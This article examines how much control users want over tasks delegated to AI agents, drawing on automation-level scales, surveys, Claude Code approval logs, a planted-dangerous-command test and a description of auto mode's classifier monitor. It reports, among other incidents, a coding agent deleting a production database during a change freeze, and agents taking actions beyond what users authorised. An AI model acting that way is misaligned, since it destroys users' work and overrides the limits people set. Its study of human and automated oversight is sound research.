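# How much control users want over decisions delegated to AI agents

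## What control over a delegated decision consists of

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf. It can search websites, send messages, edit files and spend money. A delegated decision is a choice that a person hands to an agent and that the agent then carries out. In the 1970s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took up the question of how much control a person should keep over such decisions in their work on remotely operated vehicles. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that this older research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas ordinary users now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language.

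Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's Thursday evening flight. She has a meeting in another city at ten on Friday morning, so she asks an AI agent to rebook her. She could choose the goal, set limits beforehand, approve the plan, approve each step, watch the agent work, interrupt it, and undo what it did. She can keep some of these controls and give up the others.

The user sets the goal and the limits before the agent acts. Only the passenger knows whether she must make the meeting or would rather skip it and fly cheaply on Saturday. She can also tell the agent to spend at most $200 more and to leave the hotel booking alone. Instructions like these are standing rules, which settle in advance whether the agent may take a whole class of actions, must ask first, or must never take them. Developers who use software agents do much the same with settings and custom instructions, according to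 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), though they still felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

Users can approve an agent's whole plan or a single step. A passenger changing her flight might review a plan to search three airlines, buy a seat on the 6 a.m. flight and claim a refund for the old ticket. Reading it lets her catch a misunderstanding before the agent spends any money. With a confirmation prompt, the agent asks her to approve one specific action before taking it, such as paying a $140 fare difference. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a plan preview before consequential work begins, and a confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. Both are useful because a step may need separate approval even after the user has approved the plan, for example if the fare has doubled by the time the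 agent reaches the payment page.

Watching an agent work gives the user limited control. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and described a "watch mode", in which the agent requires the user's direct supervision while it works on sensitive sites such as a bank's website or an email account. They warn that a user who has to watch may still grow complacent or distracted. Watching also achieves little unless the user can step in, either by pausing or stopping the agent or by taking over and working in the browser herself. Stopping the agent immediately can cause problems too. If an agent is changing a passenger's seat and she stops it after it has given up her old seat but before it has bought a new one, she is left with no seat, so the agent may have to finish the step or roll it back.

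The override is the passenger's power to stop, change or reverse what the agent has chosen. Alongside stop, pause and takeover, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists going back to an earlier step and letting the agent continue from there. This reverses the agent's work but does not necessarily reverse its effects. Whether the passenger can undo a purchase, for example, depends on the fare rules.

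Which of these controls a person has depends on how the developer sets up the agent as well as on the model inside it. Wang and colleagues came to this view after sorting 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only after the deletion was complete. All 12 kinds occurred both when the user took part in each contribution the agent made and when the agent took the lead, so failures can still happen with a person involved at every step. These incidents are not enough to determine how much that involvement helps, because they come from two public databases of reported failures and nobody knows how many sessions passed without a failure.

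### Levels of automation

The best-known attempt to put degrees of control on one scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance. The scale has ten levels. For the cancelled flight it runs roughly like this:

1. The passenger does everything and the computer gives no help.
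2. The computer lists all the available flights.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It books the one it recommends if she approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to object, then books.
7. It books, and always tells her afterwards.
8. It books, and tells her only if she asks.
9. It books, and tells her only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores her.

For a busy person the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because it changes what happens if the user does nothing. A passenger who has switched her phone off gets no flight at level 5 and the computer's choice at level 6. Above level 6 she has no say before the purchase, and the levels differ mainly in what the computer tells her about it.

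Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but argued that a single system can have a different level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The passenger might let the agent collect and rank every flight, choose among the top three herself, and then have the agent fill in the forms and pay. Automation is then low for selection and high for the other three functions. A single number for the whole task would hide the fact that she picks the flight, which is the part she cares about. It would also imply that more automation always means less control, even though an agent that does all the searching may only have saved her a chore.

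But the functions affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. If an agent's ranking leaves a 7 a.m. train off the shortlist, the passenger choosing from that list never gets the chance to reject the train, so she has less control over the choice than she thinks.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role it leaves to the user. To illustrate the differences, the paper describes how an imagined agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would behave at each level when asked for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The table applies the five roles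 to the flight example.

| User's role | Controls the agent must offer | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user does the planning; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | The passenger searches; the agent suggests search terms and fills in a form on request |
| Collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | The agent compares flights while she deals with the hotel, and she can take over its part |
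| Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | The agent plans and rebooks, and asks on the way whether arrival time matters more than price |
| Approver | Prompts for consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can adjust | The agent picks the 6 a.m. flight and waits for a yes before it pays |
| Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent rebooks; she can read the log or shut it down |

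Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as something developers can choose separately from its capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which is reduced if the agent has few tools. An agent that has only a calculator and runs in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. Users have reason to care about both, since how far an agent will go before checking with them is a separate concern from what it can affect.

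*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's in-house agents by risk, adopts all five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. The roles are less useful to users who do not know which one they hold. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how extensively the agent might act on it.

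Giving the user one role for a whole agent is also too coarse, for much the same reason that one level is. The passenger may want to be an approver for payments and an observer for seat selection. It makes more sense for designers to give each kind of task its own autonomy level, which sets how far the agent may go in that task before it must involve the user.

Neither scale accounts for whether the user can undo an action. The upper end of the ten-level scale covers what the computer reports, and none of the controls that Feng and colleagues require lets the user reverse an action. This omission matters because a passenger who only observes, but has a day to cancel the new ticket for free, may well have more control over the outcome than one who gets a single prompt for a non-refundable fare.

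### Permission and information

An agent may stop to ask the user something because it lacks information or because it lacks permission. When rebooking a flight, for example, it may need to ask which of two airports the passenger can reach by six in the morning. If the only seat left costs $900 more than the original one, the agent may already have all the information it needs to book it, but it still has a reason to ask for permission.

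*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests AI models on the difference between needing a fact and needing permission. A model reads an instruction, some context and one proposed action, then chooses among four responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. An agent that asks which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means is requesting a fact, while one that asks whether to delete a file permanently is requesting permission, which it may need even when it knows every fact. Better search or memory can often supply a missing fact without the agent having to ask the user, but neither can replace the user's permission.

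The difference also affects whether a "yes" is enough. In one part of the test, the models carried out tasks with simulated tools and received a plain go-ahead whenever they stopped to ask a question. This resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time. It resolved mixed questions far less reliably, as one would expect, because a yes to "shall I book the early flight, and which card should I use?" doesn't tell the agent which card to use.

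The distinction also applies to the five roles. A consultant mostly supplies information, including her own preferences, while an approver mostly gives permission. In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent asks a consultant what she wants from the final report, whereas it chooses a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it.

Delegating a task seems to give an agent some unspoken permission, though people seem to differ over how much. Pochampally had three computer-science students label the 156 scenarios in the test. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the action and context stayed the same and only the instruction changed. For example, an agent moved a calendar meeting to 3 p.m. after being told either to move it or only to review the calendar for conflicts. The share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user had not asked for the action, but in 8 of the 12 cases the majority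 would still have let the agent go ahead. The students agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act at all (0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and less on which of the four responses was right (0.44). Three students and a handful of situations are thin evidence about users in general.

### Three senses of "want"

An agent over-asks when it stops to ask but its user would have wanted it to go ahead, and under-asks when it goes ahead but its user would have wanted a say. Both definitions depend on what the user wants, which can mean at least three things: what she says she wants when asked (her stated preference), what her behaviour suggests she wants (her revealed preference), or what she would choose if she understood the consequences and were paying attention.

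People's behaviour may not show how much control they want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests that coding agents make. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, they advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may be tired of the prompts. A refusal is also ambiguous, since it may rule out one action or the whole approach.

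The three senses of control can conflict even over a small purchase. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants answered questions about a travel assistant before they began their task. One was whether it should buy an optional add-on or pass they had not asked for, and they could answer "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Suppose a passenger answers "Ask me first". While rebooking her flight, the agent sends her twelve prompts, including ones about her seat, her loyalty number and an email to the hotel. She approves them all, including one for a $60 lounge pass. When she sees the charge a week later, she says she would have refused the pass and would rather not have seen the other eleven prompts.

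An agent that learned from her taps would buy the pass next time without asking. An agent that took her first answer as a wish to approve everything would send all twelve prompts again. In the third sense, she wanted one prompt that she would notice, and neither agent would give her that. Her lapse would not be unusual. Salerno and colleagues report that, in that study, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had requested or authorised.

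Nobody can observe the third sense, so someone has to estimate it, perhaps by asking the passenger again once she can see how things turned out. The estimate is useful for deciding which prompts to drop and which to make hard to miss. It is a poor reason for the agent to go further than she has allowed, because she may still be withholding permission even if the agent predicts her preferences correctly. If she has told the agent to ask before it buys extras, it has to ask about the lounge pass, even when it is right that she would enjoy the lounge.

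## Asking people how much they want to hand over

How much control people say they want depends heavily on the question. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 61% of US adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, compared with 55% a year earlier, and only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. These figures are little help to someone designing an agent, because "AI in their lives" covers an employer's hiring software as well as an assistant a person chose to install.

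Polls about final decisions have a similar problem. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in which fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. These are decisions institutions make about people. Someone who insists that a human decide on their loan might still be glad to let an agent choose their plane seat.

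Even surveys about one kind of delegation, such as shopping, can find opposite majorities. In a survey for the advertising agency Croud, 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the transaction themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026). Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* reports a Visa survey in which six in ten US consumers would not let AI spend any amount without approval. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them.

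Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap. Croud's figure includes anyone who would allow a single unapproved purchase, perhaps of groceries, while Visa's question draws attention to the money and the missing approval. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since Visa's result leaves at most four in ten who would allow some unapproved spending, compared with Croud's seven in ten. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how people shop. Designers can't infer from any of the three figures whether a passenger wants to approve a $140 fare difference.

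### Asking about particular tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about particular tasks between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI before. The survey used 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine domains of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every domain, which gave 2,601 ratings. Because the same people rated every domain, differences between domains such as travel and mental health cannot come from different kinds of people answering.

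The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

| Domain | One of its five scenarios | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skill development | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
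| Household and home management | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace and professional support | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work and content creation | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

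People chose full automation in 15.0% of all answers and no automation in 16.0%, so they wanted something in between in the other 69%. Personal finance and household management have almost the same mean, but both extremes were more common than average for finance. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 17.0% of finance answers and none of it in 18.7%, so an agent set to the finance average would suit neither group.

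Each domain also groups tasks with different stakes. Travel includes writing a packing list, finding a restaurant and booking a flight, and a bad packing list does much less harm than a bad booking. Each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few to rank the scenarios against one another, so the 2.40 for travel isn't good evidence that users would let an agent buy tickets.

The survey's length may also have introduced error. Each person faced up to 22 questions about each of nine scenarios, with the domains always in the same order, and may have answered the last ones less carefully. It is somewhat reassuring that the means do not fall steadily from the first domain to the last, but a designer who copies this method should shuffle the domains and ask fewer questions.

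### Four separate questions

Wheeler and colleagues argue that delegation has four parts, which a survey should measure separately. In the cancelled flight example, execution is how much of the searching, booking and form-filling the agent does. Collaboration is how much the passenger takes part in that work. Leadership is who directs the work, for instance by deciding to look at trains when the flights are full. Authority is who has the final say over a consequential action such as paying.

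These parts are not always correlated. People who wanted the AI to take more of a lead also tended to want more automation. But how much collaboration they thought a task required was almost unrelated to how much of the task they wanted the AI to do, once the researchers adjusted for their other answers. A single slider from "I do it" to "the agent does it" would therefore lose information.

The survey measured only some of the four well. On collaboration, respondents estimated how much "would be needed for successful completion", which is a prediction of what the AI can manage. A passenger may believe that an agent could rebook her flight alone and still want to be involved. No multiple-choice question covered final authority.

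Both gaps are easy to fill. To learn how much collaboration a passenger wants, a designer can ask how involved the passenger would like to be even if the agent did not need her. For authority, a specific case works better than an abstract question. For example, if the agent finds a seat that costs $140 more, should it buy the seat, ask first, or not buy it? If she says "ask first", the designer can then ask what the agent should do if she has not replied within an hour and the seat is about to be sold.

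The lack of a question on authority matters because Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps control of consequential decisions. Their evidence is mostly open answers, in which everyone who wanted at least a little automation described how the AI should do the task. A researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by content, often putting one answer under several headings.

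People asked for help or joint work in 66.2% of the answers, asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0%, and did both in 25.6%. One participant wanted the AI to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", which is bounded autonomy. But people explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves in only 8.8% of the answers, or about 190.

The share of people who want the final say is probably higher than 8.8%. The question did not mention approval, and people leave out things they take for granted. Many of the scenarios, such as finding a film to watch, also involve nothing to approve. The 66.2% figure can't be used as an estimate either, because it includes answers like "Help me check things and remind me", and a person who wants reminders may not care who makes the final decision. Some people plausibly want bounded autonomy, but this survey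 cannot show how many.

The open answers show more clearly what people want from particular tasks. For appointment scheduling, 76.8% asked the AI to carry out the task, whereas for support in emotional distress, 91.9% asked for help or company in thinking it through. One person was happy for an agent to cancel a subscription without them but wanted proof afterwards. A designer who asked only about approval beforehand would not learn this.

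### Who wants more automation

Of the factors Wheeler and colleagues measured, trust in the agent was most closely associated with wanting automation. Their regression estimated how each factor related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the other factors constant. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation on a 0-to-4 scale. At that rate, people at the top of the trust scale would want about 1.9 points more than people at the bottom, twice the gap between travel and mental health.

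The other effects were smaller. People who had already used AI for the same task wanted 0.16 more automation. Desired automation rose by 0.07 with each extra point of expected savings and fell by 0.08 with each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. That last result is a reason to ask people whether they enjoy a task, since someone who likes planning trips may turn down an AI agent that does it well.

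None of these figures shows what would happen if a designer raised people's trust. Participants rated their trust and their wish for automation within a few minutes of each other, so the two answers may partly express one attitude. The figure for prior use is also ambiguous. People may want more automation because AI did the task well, or they may have tried AI because they already liked the idea of automation.

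Participants worried about privacy most in mental health and personal finance (3.32 out of 5 in each) and least in learning (2.34). Surprisingly, after adjustment, privacy concern had almost no relation to the amount of automation they wanted (estimate 0.003, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). Even at the edges of that interval, going from no concern to extreme concern would shift the amount they wanted by less than 0.2 points.

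Users may still care about privacy. The regression held trust constant, and someone who expects an agent to leak her bank details will probably trust it less, so the effect of trust may include some of the effect of privacy. Privacy may also influence which accounts she lets the agent open, which is a separate decision from how much of the task she hands over.

### What workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked people similar questions about their own jobs. Between January and May 2025 they collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. Each worker described their work in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done before. On average, workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after being prompted to consider job loss and how much they enjoyed the work.

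Workers also placed each task on a five-point "Human Agency Scale". At 1 the AI handles the task alone, at 3 the human and the AI are equal partners, and at 5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts used the same scale to rate what was technically feasible. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for 26.9% they chose the same level. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

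Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers their desired level, but they again asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively. The 47.5% could therefore mean that workers want to keep more control than the technology requires, or that they rate the technology less highly than the experts do. The experts themselves agreed only moderately (0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). Workers who chose level 3 or above could tick reasons for their choice, including that the task involved high-stakes decisions they would like to control. A question built around that reason would come much closer to measuring how much control they want.

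Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of work, motives that customers don't share. Ticket agents and travel clerks rated having AI trace customers' lost baggage at 1.50 out of 5, one of the two lowest scores in the workers' survey. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues included chasing a lost bag among its travel scenarios. For passengers this is a chore, so a company building a baggage agent would hear different opinions of it from clerks and travellers.

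Shao and colleagues also found that the task accounted for only about 5% of the variation in workers' desire for automation, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The rest reflects other differences between people and noise in individual ratings. The share rose to about 40% for a set of 238 tasks, but a rise was expected because the researchers had picked tasks that workers agreed on and felt strongly about. The average rating for a task is therefore a weak guide to what a particular user wants.

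### Reactions to a staged agent

People may find it easier to say when they want control while they watch an agent work. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, set up this situation at Apple with 20 employees, 14 of them engineers. Participants typed requests to what they believed was an AI agent and watched it click through a holiday rental site or an online shop. A researcher in another room was actually controlling the mouse. Participants thought aloud and could press a button to interrupt.

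The researchers planned some of the agent's behaviour to provoke a reaction. It had to search for a trip to "Springfield" when there were several places with that name, got stuck in a loop looking for a product in a colour that did not exist, and picked the wrong dates. In the rental scenario it went on to make a payment, and in the shopping scenario it opened a chat with customer service.

Participants consistently wanted the agent to pause before it did anything irreversible, such as paying for a booking they could not cancel. They also wanted a pause before it contacted another person on their behalf. One participant found it "a bit scary" when the agent seemed about to start a voice call. Some wanted a pause when the agent had to choose between quite different products, especially if they were still exploring and might never learn about the other option. Unfamiliarity could matter even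 when little was at stake. For example, one participant would want to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time.

Participants did not want to hear about every click. One wanted the agent to log in, add the payment method and do everything else silently until the last step before the purchase. Another predicted that people would let an agent buy small things like pizza once it had worked correctly a few times. Several thought the agent should settle minor ambiguities itself, for example by checking a calendar for missing travel dates. Some preferred to do other work and read a summary at the end when they had a specific goal and were confident in the agent.

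Cheng and colleagues conclude that users switch between reviewing and controlling as the task changes. This fits the earlier point that each kind of task needs its own autonomy level. It also suggests that the level may have to change within a task, since the participant who wanted the agent to stay silent until the payment page wanted a say once it got there.

The study covered only twenty employees of one technology company, so it cannot show how common any of these wishes is. Cheng and colleagues warn that participants may also have said what they thought their colleagues wanted to hear. The study is better used as a source of situations to include in a larger survey, such as a first-time task, a message to a stranger or a small repeat purchase.

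### How surveys mislead

People who volunteer for a survey about AI tend to know it well. Of Wheeler and colleagues' participants, 61.9% had a positive attitude towards AI and 54% used a language model at least daily. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of US adults used AI every day. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 9% of adults are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 52% are more concerned than excited. Pew asked a different question, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large.

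People who use AI more often tend to be willing to hand over more. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports that in June 2026, 28% of Americans would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight. The share was 52% among people who used AI at least daily and 8% among those who never used it. The proportion of daily users in Wheeler and colleagues' sample is about twice that in the Rutgers sample, so Wheeler and colleagues' means probably overstate how much the general public would hand over. Reporting results separately for frequent, occasional and new users would show how answers vary with familiarity.

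A second problem is that the agents are hypothetical. A person asked to imagine an AI that "could do this task completely" assumes it makes no mistakes, and faces no consequences for answering carelessly. This carelessness shows in the prices people said they would pay for a single use of an automated service. The median was $10, but one answer was $200,000.

The staged agent at Apple was more realistic, but participants still had to predict their own habits. They watched it closely during the session, then said they would be unlikely to do so in real life because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. Researchers can test such predictions with experiments that put a price on control or with logs of what users approve.

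Answers also go out of date as agents improve. Shao and colleagues finished collecting their survey answers in May 2025, and they expect changes in both what is feasible and what workers want. Answers about how much human involvement a task needs probably go out of date fastest, because every improvement in the agent changes the correct answer. People's wish to approve their own payments depends less on what the agent can do, and may last longer.

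Polls give little support for the idea that people will want less control as they get used to better AI. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. In Pew's polls, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since. These polls measure general attitudes, and how much control people want over their own agents may change differently. A designer can check by recording the date of each answer and what the agent could do at the time, then asking the same users again after a major upgrade.

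## Reading what users do with approval prompts

Unlike surveys, logs of agent use record choices people made while doing their own work. Anthropic has published two sets of such data on Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed an approval prompt before running a command or changing a file. Users could approve or refuse each action, write rules that allowed some commands without a prompt, or turn the prompts off.

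### Why approvals and interruptions both rise

The first data set, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

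People who want fewer prompts also step in more often, because a user who approves every action has already had a chance to object and has little reason to interrupt. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to rename a function and does not want it to touch her test files. If prompts are on, she sees the request to edit a test file and refuses, but if they are off, she notices the edit on her screen and presses stop. The log records the same objection as a refusal in the first case and an interruption in the second.

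Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than an objection or a wish for more control. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code (7%), or had changed their requirements (5%).

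The number of interruptions also depends on how often the agent stops by itself, since a good question early on may make a later interruption unnecessary. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it stopped to ask for approval in 11% of cases.

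Anthropic takes the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect the time new users took to find the setting, since they started with prompts on.

The most experienced users are also unusual. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in mid-February must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked giving the agent more freedom may have stopped using it well before reaching that point. The 40% therefore describes heavy users who stayed, and new users won't necessarily develop the same habits.

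Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures count interventions per session instead of per turn, so they don't contradict the others. They suggest that a more capable agent can need less correcting.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

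The second data set accompanied a change to Claude Code's default in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The contrast shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command, and it is easy to change because the work hasn't started. But users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they caught.

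The 97% approval rate has several possible explanations. Perhaps nearly all the commands were harmless and useful, and attentive users would have approved nearly all of them too. Users may have relied on an agent that had served them well, or they may have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users were approving them by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure how many commands users should have refused.

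The rate also depends on which actions trigger a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage, cut the number of Claude Code prompts by 84%. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, a refusal rate of 3%. If a sandbox removes 840 prompts that they would have approved anyway, they refuse 30 out of 160, or almost 19%, although the users themselves haven't changed.

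Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In addition, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

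These users wanted fewer prompts, but they may not have wanted to give the agent so much freedom. A programmer who allows every Python command may only want to run her tests without clicking each time. The 62% also includes both people who turned off one kind of prompt and people who turned off all of them. And users who would have liked fewer prompts but never changed the default look the same in the data as users who wanted every prompt. Defaults influence investors in a similar way.

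Incident reports suggest that some users give up control because approval prompts wear them out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the user had approved a prompt that did not explain what the action would do to their files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

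### Testing whether people read the prompts

Anthropic also tested how people respond to a permission prompt they should reject. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

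The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode had let through, so using both would have caught 943 and missed 110. With people this inattentive, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

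Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The decline is consistent with people losing attention, though Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts might differ from the rest, for instance by approving everything quickly.

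People working on their own projects might do better than 13.6%. The testers weren't risking their own files and were paid for a coding task, so they had little reason to examine each command. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The test is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a familiar kind of prompt, though the exact figure may not apply to real work.

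A different set-up produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions in a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants refused about 60% of these.

The participants had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and could reasonably refuse more than a third of the actions. A programmer might see dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one. The two studies also measured different things. Some participants may have approved overreach because they liked the idea. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

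The wording of a prompt probably also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log of an agent's actions with a display that organised the same evidence around the consequence of the next action. Reviewers using the display approved fewer unsafe actions, although the sample was too small to be confident of the difference. A low catch rate may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

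### Habituation and earned trust

Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt that appears often and rarely matters. Researchers studied it in security warnings long before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite Vance and colleagues (2018), who used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments, as evidence that repeated exposure to warnings can reduce attention. They also cite Felt and colleagues (2012), who found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

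With coding agents, habituation is hard to distinguish from earned trust. If an agent improves, a sensible reviewer will approve more of its work and may check it less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone must review before it is added.

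The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. It was 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Reviewers became more willing to approve agents' code in particular, not just code in general. In January 2025, they approved agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same codebases (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved the agents' requests about 10 percentage points more often. Approval was also more closely related to a reviewer's own experience than to the date, which is some evidence against the idea that every reviewer was responding to the same improvements in the agents.

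Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that a reviewer who had come to trust the agent more would still inspect its code as closely. This seems doubtful. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. Trusting an agent also normally means checking it less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code got better.

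Planting known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, avoids this problem. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors over time, the decline can't be due to the agent doing better work. This approach would be even more convincing if the reviewers were working on projects they cared about.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic responded to these findings by automating most approvals. In auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A second model, the classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands and changes to files outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot influence its decision.

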